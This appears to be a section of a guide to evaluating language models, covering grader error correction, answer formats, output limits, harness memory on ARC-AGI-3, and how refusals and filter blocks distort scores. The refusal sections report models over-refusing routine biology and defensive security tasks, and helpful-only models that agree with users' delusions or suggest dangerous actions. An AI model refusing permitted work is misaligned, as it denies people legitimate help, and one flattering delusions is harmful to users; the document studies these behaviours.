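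√[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²u(1 − u)/m₀ + θ²v(1 − v)/m₁] / (1 − u − v)

With 1,000 test answers and 100 human-graded answers of each kind, the weak model's corrected score is 40%, with a 95% margin of error of about 11 points. The uncorrected score of 54% has a margin of only 3 points, so it looks precise even though it is wrong. Grading 200 randomly chosen answers by hand, without the automatic grader, would give a margin of about 7 points, so this grader is not worth using. If the grader made each kind of error only 2% of the time, the margin would be about 4 points, and automatic grading would be worthwhile.

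Lee and colleagues made the same comparison for seven models that judged which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on such pairs, none was accurate enough to beat human grading with the same number of human labels. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. Matching an answer to a reference is usually easier than predicting a preference, so matchers are more likely to be worth using.

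The correction can make a comparison worse if the grader's error rates differ between models. Suppose two models each answer 60% of the questions correctly, and the grader accepts every right answer. If it also accepts 10% of one model's wrong answers and 30% of the other's, perhaps because the second model hedges more, they score 64% and 72%. A correction that uses the same error rates for both models will not remove this gap.

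Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case in MMLU-Pro's biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but its raw score was 12.7 points lower when Mistral Large graded the answers. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points behind. Using separate error rates for each model gave a difference near zero, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. The correction divides by 1 − u − v, which was only about 0.09 for Gemma's answers, so it magnified every error.

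Fiedler got more stable results from PPI++. This method starts with the accuracy people measured on a sample of the model's own answers, then adjusts it up or down depending on whether the automatic grader scores the full test higher or lower than the sample. It gives this adjustment little weight when the grader is poor. In the biology comparison, PPI++ put the right model ahead, but by 15 points instead of 4.8. Evaluators should therefore have people grade answers from every model they compare, and report *u* and *v* for each.

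### The same questions in both formats

Models usually score lower without answer options, but on some questions they do better without them. In *LongAudioSpan*, Huang, Chu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,080 questions about recordings between ten minutes and almost three hours long, and asked each one with four options and again without. Language models graded the free answers against a list of criteria. A score of at least 80% counted as right, and a score of at most 20% counted as wrong. The table shows the results for five commercial models, as percentages of all question-model pairs. The remaining 39% of free answers got partial scores.

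| | Free answer right | Free answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice right | 21% | 19% |
| Multiple choice wrong | 6% | 15% |

Excluding partial scores, the models were right in multiple choice but not in free answers on about 31% of pairs, and the reverse was true for about 10%.

Part of this imbalance comes from guessing and elimination. GPT-5.4 scored 41% on the multiple-choice questions without hearing the recordings. If the five models also scored 41% without relevant knowledge on the 34% of pairs where their free answers were wrong, that would account for about 14 of the 19 points.

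Some of the rest reflects a real difference between recognising an answer and producing it. On a question about when a customer first speaks in a ten-minute recording, all five models picked 08:12 from four options. Without options, their answers ranged from 01:14 to 08:44, and two quoted the customer's opening words correctly but gave the wrong time. The multiple-choice score would mislead someone who needs a model to find when something happens, though the models had some information about what happened in the recording.

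The 6% is also substantial, because it means that when a model's free answer was right, it still chose the wrong option more than a fifth of the time. On one question, all five models gave the right answer in their own words, but four chose a more dramatic wrong option when they saw the list.

Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, compared free answers with multiple choice on real medical cases, most of them with X-rays or scans. Six cases appeared in both formats, and seven chatbots answered each, giving 42 pairs of answers. An orthopaedic surgeon graded the answers, and a panel of 19 physicians reviewed the grades. In 16 pairs, the chatbot passed in only one format, 10 times with a free answer and 6 times with multiple choice.

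The graders' notes suggest why answer options made some cases harder and others easier. Without options, a chatbot could pass by mentioning every reasonable treatment, but with them it had to choose one. On a case with two fractures, the options seem to have helped. Four chatbots passed with them and only two without, and most of those that failed without them missed the second fracture or didn't diagnose the injury. The grading standards also differed, because a multiple-choice answer needed sound reasoning as well as the right letter to pass, while a free answer had to amount to acceptable care.

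These numbers are too small to show that either format is easier. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 6 would happen 45% of the time. With 16 changed results, the split would have to be at least 13 to 3 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the true ratio is 10 to 6, an evaluator would need about 62 changed results, or roughly 160 independent pairs, to reach that level. The 42 pairs in *ClinEdge* are not independent, since they come from only six cases. One case, about the neck, accounts for 6 of the 10 changes in favour of free answers, and without it the split is 4 to 6.

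The imbalance in *LongAudioSpan* is much too large to be due to chance. If all five models always behaved alike on a question, there would be only about 1,080 independent pairs, but the split would still be roughly 205 to 65.

A chatbot can change its answer even when the format stays the same, so changed results alone don't show that format has an effect. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the effect is real because the 95% interval for the share of changed results, 25% to 53%, excludes zero, but they ran each version only once and report that some chatbots gave different answers to the same case on different dates. The chatbots passed 8 of the 42 multiple-choice versions and 12 of the 42 free-answer versions. If passing one version had nothing to do with passing the other, those rates would produce about 15 changed results, close to the 16 observed. Either the formats test very different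 things or the individual results are very noisy. An evaluator has to run each format several times to tell which, as in the permutation test.

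## Checking output limits and the test setup

Even a perfect grader will mark a model wrong if its reply stops before the answer. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens a model may produce, and the working and the final answer often share that cap. Suppose the cap in the flour question is 50 tokens, and the model needs 60 to work out the answer of 450 grams. The reply stops mid-calculation, and a program that takes the last number as the answer might record "300 grams", a figure from the question. The model would then seem unable to do arithmetic.

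Other parts of the setup can cause the same problem. A strict answer format may leave the model no room to work through the task. The harness is the software that feeds tasks to the model, offers it tools, keeps its memory and records its answers. It may drop information that the model needs.

These faults matter most in tests of dangerous abilities, because companies cite low scores as evidence that a model is safe. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) lists several cases. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with a better setup, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta was right that the model had no dangerous cyber abilities, but its tests had not shown this. On part of RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6, while the evaluation organisation METR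 had found 0.51 for the same model. Anthropic says its scores are not directly comparable with METR's.

### Long puzzles and short budgets

A 2025 dispute about puzzles shows how hard it can be to tell an output limit from a lack of ability. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle whose size they could vary. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models had to list every move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could use up to 64,000 tokens, and the researchers analysed 25 attempts at each size.

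Accuracy fell to almost zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at seven or eight disks. The models also wrote out less reasoning as they approached that size, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had a fundamental limitation.

They also compared models with and without room to reason before answering. On small puzzles, the models did as well or better without it. On medium-sized puzzles, reasoning first clearly helped, so a test that switched it off would have hidden an ability. On the largest puzzles, both versions failed.

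Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the test had confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out every move. To move the largest of *n* disks, a player must first move the other *n* − 1 out of the way, then move them back on top. The shortest solution therefore takes M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 moves, or 2ⁿ − 1. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, the list of moves takes about 10(2ⁿ − 1) tokens.

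| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Share of a 64,000-token budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

No model could have listed the moves for 13 disks within its output budget, so failures at that size are not evidence about reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues removed all sizes above 12 from a revised version of their paper. But the budget does not explain the failures at eight disks, where a model could have written the whole solution 25 times. Lawsen first assumed that models repeat the full list after every move, which would make them run out of budget at six or seven disks, close to where they failed. Commenters pointed out that the models don't do this, and Lawsen corrected the calculation.

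Lawsen then suggested that models stop early because they misestimate how much they can output. One model stopped partway through a solution "to avoid making this too long". This may explain some failures, but many of the models made illegal or wrong moves long before they stopped. The first error typically came around move 40 with eight disks and within about the first 100 moves with ten disks.

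Accuracy could also collapse on long puzzles even if a model was equally reliable at every step, because small errors add up. If each token is right with probability *p*, the chance of getting *T* tokens right in a row is pᵀ. At 99.99% per token, a model would complete 10,000 tokens without a mistake less than 37% of the time.

The results don't fit a constant error rate, though. With ten disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often made its first error around move 100, which suggests an error rate of about 1% per move. At that rate it would complete the 31 moves for five disks only 73% of the time, but its accuracy with five disks was nearly perfect. With 12 disks it went wrong before move 50. Each move apparently became less reliable as the number of disks grew. Random token choice was not the main cause of the failures either. When Shojaee and colleagues set DeepSeek-R1 to always pick the most probable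 token, its accuracy collapsed at eight disks instead of nine.

### Which criticisms held up

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output-limit explanation more directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. They ran this ten times for each size from three to ten disks. No single reply had to be long, but success still fell sharply from around eight disks. Reply length therefore can't be the only cause. Accumulated errors could still explain the drop, because one wrong move ended an attempt.

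The researchers also had two copies of the model take turns. This was meant to remove one obstacle but added another. Results were worse, with trouble starting at four disks. The copies mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

Lawsen's test asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, did very well using fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen could not afford enough trials for a precise result. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are probably in the models' training data, so writing one is weak evidence that a model can follow the steps itself. They had also tried putting the solution method in the prompt, but the models still failed at almost the same point. The models most likely knew the method but could not reliably carry it out step by step for eight or more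 disks. Anyone claiming that a model "can solve the Tower of Hanoi" therefore has to specify whether they mean that it knows the method or that it can carry it out.

The criticism of another puzzle, River Crossing, was entirely right. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is also present. With three seats in the boat, six or more pairs cannot all get across. Shojaee and colleagues had counted failures on these unsolvable cases against the models. They later limited the test to five pairs or fewer and argued that their conclusion stood because most models failed with three pairs, which need only 11 moves.

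Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got as many as 100 pairs across in a boat with four seats. The 197 crossings follow one simple pattern, in which one pair stays in the boat and ferries the others over a pair at a time, so that every actor is always with the right agent. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and three seats, where far fewer sequences of moves work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is. An evaluator should also confirm that every puzzle has a solution before using it.

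### Strict answer formats

Many tests require JSON, a notation that stores data in labelled fields, because programs can read it easily. A model that works out 450 grams but forgets a closing bracket may get no credit. A single "answer" field leaves no more room for working than the one-letter instruction did, but placing a "working" field before it lets the model write out its working before it answers.

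*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that format restrictions lowered models' scores on reasoning tasks, and that stricter formats generally did more harm. The order of the fields was part of the reason. On one task, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put its answer before its reasoning when it had to use JSON, so the reasoning could not improve the answer.

Some software enforces a format by blocking every token that would break it, a technique called constrained decoding. In *CRANE*, Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) found that strict enforcement often weakens reasoning. They let models reason freely and constrained only the parts of the output that needed it, which improved accuracy by up to 10 percentage points on symbolic reasoning tests.

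Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) found the opposite effect in *JSONSchemaBench*, where constrained decoding raised accuracy by up to about 4% on tasks that included school mathematics. These results are compatible, because the formats in that study allowed step-by-step reasoning before the answer. A strict format seems to do most harm when it prevents such reasoning, and it can help by reducing slips in the final answer. An evaluator who needs JSON can let the model reason in plain text first and convert only its conclusion.

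Retries also reduce the effect of formatting errors. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind a benchmark discussed below, provides testing software that accepts a game move as plain text or JSON and prompts the model again if the JSON is invalid. The evaluator should still record how many retries each model needs, since someone using the model without such software will see those errors.

### Training gains that start from a low score

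A bad setup can also make training look more effective than it is. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of mathematics problems but puts a third of its right answers where the grading program can't find them. It scores 40%. Training that teaches it only where to put the answer raises the score to 60%, and the developers report a gain of 20 points in mathematical reasoning. If *a*₀ and *a*₁ are the shares the model can solve before and after training, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the shares of those that the test masks, the reported gain, leaving lucky answers aside, is

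a₁(1 − m₁) − a₀(1 − m₀)

This can be large even when *a*₁ equals *a*₀.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) found signs of this in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*. They examined papers that reported better reasoning after reinforcement learning, some of them with very little training data or unusual reward signals. Many of the reported scores from before training were well below what other evaluators had measured for the same models. In some cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model in a proper test.

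Those papers may still describe a real change in behaviour, such as learning to finish an answer in the expected format. To claim a gain in reasoning, developers need to find the best prompt and settings for the untrained model too, and grade both models the same way. Showing the untrained model a few solved examples in the required format is a useful control. If the examples close most of the gap, the training mainly improved how the model presents its answers.

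### What the harness remembers

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple, unfamiliar computer games. The model gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. A player who forgot each earlier attempt would play badly, so the score depends heavily on what the harness carries over from one action to the next.

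OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in the official ARC-AGI-3 test. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) traces much of the low score to the harness. After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its past moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest parts. The game screens are grids of up to 64 by 64 cells, so at one character per cell, the record could hold at most about 42 full-size screens.

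OpenAI kept the private reasoning and replaced the cuts with compaction, which summarises older material when the record gets too long. On the benchmark's public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI stood to benefit from this result, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect in its own tests.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model keeps. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, these features compact long conversations and preserve its hidden reasoning between requests. The table shows Astra's scores on non-public games at different reasoning-effort settings.

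| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness made more difference than the reasoning setting. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra with reasoning set to "none" in the adapter beat its best Standard score by 34 points. That setting should leave little hidden reasoning to preserve, so compaction may account for much of the gain. To find out, an evaluator would have to switch on reasoning preservation and compaction separately. The ARC Prize testing policy is to run each test only once, so the small differences within the adapter column mean little.

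The gap persisted in the next version. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the Standard harness and 100% with the adapter, according to the ARC Prize announcement quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### Masked ability or borrowed ability?

One explanation for the gap is that the Standard harness understates what Astra can do. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view and runs them that way in its products. Removing that reasoning is a little like testing a person who must start each move with only a few notes. The adapter contains no strategies for the games, and ARC Prize does not give models tools such as code execution by default. The adapter runs were also about 3.7 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens on the games solved under both harnesses.

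The other reading is that the adapter does part of the task. Deciding what to remember is an ability in itself, and the Standard harness leaves this to the model. ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The shared interface also makes models from different companies easier to compare. Because the preserved reasoning is hidden, ARC Prize cannot inspect what it contributes.

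A harness can supply an ability that the model lacks. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-made harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness's makers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The makers had evidently built their own understanding of the first game into the harness. Astra's near-perfect adapter score came from a set of non-public games, so this explanation is unlikely for Astra.

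Tools are harder to judge. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Claude Opus 5 with access to files and a command line. The model's official score was 30.16%, on a different set of games. The model deserves credit for writing 734 scripts over 25 games, but those scripts then did some of the searching and record-keeping. ARC Prize also tested Astra with such tools and advises reading those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had none.

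In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. This distinction may change. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, predicts that the best general ideas from harnesses will be built into the models' own services. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, began as something outsiders added to a model, and OpenAI later built it into o1.

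The adapter score is better evidence of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game, because the adapter adds memory but no knowledge of the games. The Standard score measures the narrower ability to learn one with only the notes Astra chooses to keep. An evaluator could test how much note-taking limits the Standard score by telling Astra to keep fuller notes in the same harness. If the score rose close to 100%, the original low score would mostly reflect what Astra chose to write down rather than what it could work out.

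Scores from different harnesses are not comparable. Constantin reports that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. When both models used the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%.

### How to check the setup

An evaluator can look for these problems before drawing conclusions from a low score:

1. Save every full reply along with the reason it ended. Count the replies that hit the token limit, came back empty or had no answer that the program could read. (Blocks by a provider's filter need a separate count.)
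2. Read a sample of these replies, and check whether the model was making progress, had already made an error or had chosen to stop. Find the first wrong step, as Shojaee and colleagues did.
3. Double the token limit repeatedly on the same questions until the score stops rising.
4. Ask for the same answers in plain text and in the strict format, with room for working in both.
5. Read exactly what the model received late in a long task. Ask it about something that appeared only at the start, to see whether the harness has kept it.
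6. Change one feature of the harness at a time, and repeat the comparison on tasks that its makers have not seen.

The share of truncated replies shows how much a token limit could have lowered a model's score. If a model scores *s* and the limit cut off a share *t* of its replies, none of which got credit, its score without the limit should lie between *s* and *s* + *t*. This assumes that the limit did not affect the other replies, which may be false if the model has been told about the limit and shortens its working. The table gives an invented example.

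| Token limit | Score | Cut off | Possible score without the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 41% | 45% | 41–86% |
| 4,000 | 58% | 22% | 58–80% |
| 8,000 | 66% | 6% | 66–72% |
| 16,000 | 68% | 1% | 68–69% |
| 32,000 | 68% | 0% | 68% |

Here the score levels off at 68%, so the token limit no longer explains the remaining failures. If the score had still been rising at 32,000 tokens, the evaluator could report only a lower bound. But a level score does not rule out other limits. Doubling the token limit would not have helped a model solve the unsolvable River Crossing puzzle with six pairs and a three-seat boat, or restored reasoning that a harness had discarded.

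## Counting refusals and other withheld answers

Raising the token limit doesn't help when the model declines a question or the provider's filter blocks it. The evaluator has no answer to grade and can't tell whether the model would have got it right. A refusal is a missing measurement, like the silence of someone who may have seen a taboo word but didn't want to say it.

Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 questions and gets 49 of the other 70 right. It scores 49% if the evaluator counts refusals as wrong, and 49/70 = 70% if the evaluator drops them. If the model had answered every question, its accuracy could have been anywhere from 49%, with all 30 refused questions wrong, to (49 + 30)/100 = 79%, with all 30 right. The evaluator needs further evidence to narrow that range.

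To put this generally, let *r* be the share of questions the model refuses, *s* its accuracy on the questions it answers, and *q* the unknown accuracy it would have had on the refused ones. Its accuracy on the whole test would be

θ = (1 − r)s + rq

Setting *q* to 0 and then to 1 gives the two ends of the range, which are always *r* apart. Adding more questions doesn't narrow the range if the model refuses the same share of them. Sampling error widens the range further, to about 39% to 87% in this example with 100 questions and the usual 95% margins.

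The range matters most in comparisons. Suppose a second model answers all 100 questions and gets 62 right. It is 13 points ahead of the first model if refusals count as wrong, and 8 points behind if the evaluator drops them. The second model gives more right answers as the two models stand, and someone choosing a model to use may care only about that. But because 62% falls inside the first model's range, the test doesn't show which model can answer more of the questions correctly.

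### Why dropping refusals biases the score

Dropping refusals assumes that the model would have done equally well on the refused questions (*q* = *s*). If that is false, the error is

s − θ = r(s − q)

If the model would have answered 40% of the 30 refused questions correctly, its accuracy on the full test is 61%, and dropping refusals overstates it by 9 points. At 90%, its accuracy on the full test is 76%, and dropping refusals understates it by 6 points.

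Refused questions usually differ from the rest. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, analysed 2,390 requests that students made to language models while defending live computer systems in a competition. The models refused 12.2% of the requests. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (making a system harder to attack), 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, and none of those about reading system logs. They were also 2.72 times as likely to refuse when a request contained words associated with attacks, although every request was defensive.

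Suppose a test has 100 questions about logs and 100 about hardening, and a model can correctly answer 90% of the first group and 50% of the second. Its accuracy on the full test should be 70%. If it refuses at the rates Campbell found, it responds to all the log questions but only 56 of the hardening questions. It then gets about 90 + 28 = 118 right out of 156, or 76%. This score is too high because the refusals removed only hardening questions, which the model gets wrong more often.

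An evaluator can reduce this bias by averaging the accuracy on each type of question, which gives (90% + 50%)/2 = 70%. This works only if the refused hardening questions are no harder than the answered ones. Without that assumption, the accuracy could be anywhere from 59% to 81%.

Averaging by type is impossible when a model refuses a whole type of task. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests models on three biology tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every sample of one task, while refusals were rare on another. Each model's score on the refused task could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the possible range for its average over the three tasks is at least 33 percentage points wide.

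### Telling one missing answer from another

A model can fail to give an answer for several reasons, and some of them are better evidence about its ability than others.

| What happened | What the log usually contains | Evidence about ability |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's filter blocked the request | A refusal code or the provider's fixed message, and no answer from the model | None |
| The model refused | A finished reply that declines, often citing a policy or possible harm | Very little |
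| The model abstained because it was unsure | A finished reply that expresses doubt, sometimes after some working | The model was not confident, but may have partial knowledge |
| The model lacked the knowledge | A wrong answer, or a reply that names the missing fact | The model failed when asked in this way |

Filter blocks are the easiest to identify. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) searched the full record of each run for signs specific to each provider. Anthropic's service returns "refusal" as the reason the reply stopped, while OpenAI's and xAI's services return standard messages. The study set aside these blocks and any technical errors, then used a language model to read the remaining records and find cases where the tested model itself had declined. Some filters also screen the model's output, so a log may contain part of an answer followed by a refusal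 code.

The other three are harder to separate because the evaluator has to interpret what the model wrote. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) sorted replies by their stated reason, with separate codes for citing a safety policy, claiming to be unable to do the task, expressing uncertainty and lacking information. A stated reason may be wrong, though. A model that replies "I can't help with that" may be able to do the task but have learned to decline it politely. An evaluator can check by giving it a harmless task that needs the same skill.

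When a model abstains on a harmless question, the evaluator can ask for its best guess. Suppose a model says "I don't know" to 20 four-option questions and then guesses 9 of them correctly. Random guessing would do at least that well only about 4% of the time, so the model probably has some relevant knowledge. Whether it should get credit depends on the purpose of the test. A doctor may prefer a model that admits doubt, while someone measuring what the model has learned needs to know about the 9 correct guesses.

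Sorting the missing answers can also narrow the range. Suppose the filter blocked 12 of the 30 unanswered questions in the first example, and the model refused 10 and replied "I don't know" to 8. If the evaluator decides that abstentions earn no credit, only 22 answers count as missing, and the range shrinks from 49–79% to 49–71%.

### Refusals of routine biology tasks

Filters can block a large share of legitimate work. Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 pairings of ten models with different harnesses. Experts wrote 61 routine tasks based on published biology research and 46 fictional tasks with a concealed hazard. Each pairing attempted every task three times.

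The pairings refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks, and in most pairings the provider's filter caused more refusals than the model did. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model itself refused 4%. An evaluator who attributed all these refusals to the model would misjudge both what it can do and how readily it refuses.

The 4% also understates how readily GPT-5.5 refuses, because the filter blocked some tasks before the model could refuse them. The model refused about 7% of the tasks that reached it (4 of every 60). Without the filter, it might have refused between 4% and 44% of all tasks.

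The results also depend on what the evaluator asks for. In another part of the study, the models judged whether each task was acceptable instead of doing it. With GPT-5.5 in one harness, the filter again blocked 40% of the routine tasks, but the model now rejected another 20% of them. A model's judgment of a request is therefore a poor predictor of whether it would carry it out.

The pairings refused between 1% and 62% of tasks with a concealed hazard, and nearly all refused routine tasks more often. Pairings that refused more of one set also tended to refuse more of the other (correlation 0.91). Wintermute and colleagues infer that refusals depend mainly on a request's surface wording. The experts deliberately avoided obvious warning words when writing the hazardous tasks, which partly explains the gap between the two sets. They also allowed that a model might justifiably refuse some routine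 tasks, since developers can reasonably set different limits.

The study used different denominators for refusal rates and accuracy. Refusal rates cover all attempts, including the about 10% of the 5,136 runs that produced no usable output. These runs counted as not blocked, which makes the refusal rates slightly lower than if they were excluded. The accuracy of the models' verdicts covers only the runs that returned a valid verdict. If the filter was strict, that accuracy describes only the tasks the filter let through.

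### How the definition changes the count

Weidener and colleagues gave 19 models the same 141 biology prompts in May 2026. The prompts came in 47 sets of three. The prompts in each set had the same type of task but different biological subjects, one harmless, one borderline and one dual-use (open to both legitimate and harmful uses). Each model answered every prompt five times, and a panel of other language models classified the replies.

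Strict refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. The spread was almost as wide on the harmless prompts alone. Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of those, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% and GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%, while 13 of the 19 models refused 6% or less. If an evaluator used these prompts to compare knowledge of biology and counted refusals as wrong, the ranking would mostly reflect how often each model answered.

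The refusal rate depends on what counts as a refusal. Across all models, 30.2% of replies were direct refusals or deflections. Including empty, truncated and off-topic replies raises the figure to 31.5%, and also including partial answers with caveats raises it to 47.3%.

Partial answers are a particular problem when measuring ability. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only 17% of the dual-use prompts but gave partial answers to another 64%. A grader looking for complete answers would mark many of those as wrong, and the refusal count would not show that the model had held something back. The evaluator needs to mark these answers separately and include them when calculating the upper end of the range.

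Refusals also varied across eight types of task. The four Anthropic models together refused between 10% and 100% of the harmless prompts, depending on the type. This is more evidence against simply dropping refusals.

Of those models' 2,223 strict refusals, 2,218 cited a safety policy. Weidener and colleagues think this uniformity points to a small number of standard refusal messages. They say their result measures the whole service a customer uses, including any filters, not just the model. Unlike Wintermute and colleagues' method, theirs can't separate the model from the filters, because it puts filtered responses in the same category as the model's own refusals.

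A change in safeguards between model versions can also look like a change in ability. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of the harmless prompts and Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%. Suppose both models could answer 80% of the biology questions correctly and refused questions at these rates whether or not they knew the answer. If refusals were counted as wrong, Opus 4.6 would score 0.80 × 0.667 = 53% and Opus 4.7 would score 0.80 × 0.234 = 19%.

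### Testing with and without safeguards

A developer can fill in many of the missing answers by testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Developers often train helpfulness and the refusal of harmful requests together, so they may have no earlier version that lacks only the refusals. In that case, they have to make a helpful-only model, which is trained or adapted to attempt every request. They normally keep such models for internal testing.

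*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should publish results for a model tested both with and without safeguards. Testing without safeguards estimates how much harm the model could do if someone stole it or defeated its protections, while testing with them shows how well those protections work. The table gives the paper's interpretation of each combination of results.

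| | Released model reliably refuses | Released model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability without safeguards** | Low risk, even if the safeguards fail | Perhaps safe now, but the developer needs better safeguards before releasing a more capable model |
| **Dangerous ability without safeguards** | Perhaps safe as a restricted online service, but not as a download | Not safe to release without stronger safeguards |

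A failed test of dangerous knowledge doesn't alone show whether the released model lacks the knowledge or withholds it. The difference matters a great deal for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

A high refusal rate does not by itself show that safeguards work well. In Weidener and colleagues' study, Kimi K2.6 refused 95.3% of dual-use prompts but also 91.5% of harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Grok 4.20 refused 81.7% of the dual-use prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones. A report on the released model should include its refusal rates on both harmless and dangerous requests.

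When Bowen and colleagues reviewed company reports in early 2025, few covered models both with and without safeguards. OpenAI had published detailed results for both versions of its o1 model. Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version of its models but had not reported how often it still refused. Meta had described some tests as "without guardrails", but the models in those tests still refused. Outside evaluators mostly had access only to the public versions.

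Testers' access to models has improved in at least some government tests. When British and American agencies tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026, they compared it with closed American models whose system-level safeguards were off, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. This makes the comparison of ability fairer, but the public versions of the American models have those safeguards on, so the scores don't show what an ordinary customer could get them to do. Turning the safeguards off also doesn't remove any tendency to refuse that the models learned in training.

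Where possible, it is therefore worth testing the public service, the same model without the filter, and a helpful-only model. In the same example, the public service gets 49 of 100 questions right. Suppose that without the filter, the model answers the 12 blocked questions and gets 7 right. Its score rises to 56%, and only the 10 questions the model itself refused are still unanswered, so the range is now 56% to 66%. If a helpful-only model gets 5 of those 10 right, the best estimate is 61%.

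### Whether a helpful-only model is the same model

The last step in that example assumes that the helpful-only version has the same knowledge and skills as the released one. Critics can object that the helpful-only version is a different model, because training that removes refusals may also change other behaviour.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a helpful-only version of GPT-4o scored 7% on a test of misaligned behaviour, such as giving harmful advice, before any further fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on some datasets, including harmless ones, raised the score to as much as three times that.

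Five helpful-only models tested in 2026 showed other side effects. Most agreed with users who described delusions, and some suggested dangerous actions in reply to ordinary questions. The helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 still often refused harmful requests, so even a helpful-only model's results can have missing answers. A model that accepts whatever the user says may also do worse on questions that contain a false assumption, even if it knows enough to answer them.

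The same researchers then made their own helpful-only models by training several models simply to comply with harmful requests. This produced many of the same problems, while training on the same amount of harmless data did not, so the compliance training was a likely cause. When the researchers also trained the models on a written description of a consistent character, most of the problems shrank, though the models still often agreed with delusions.

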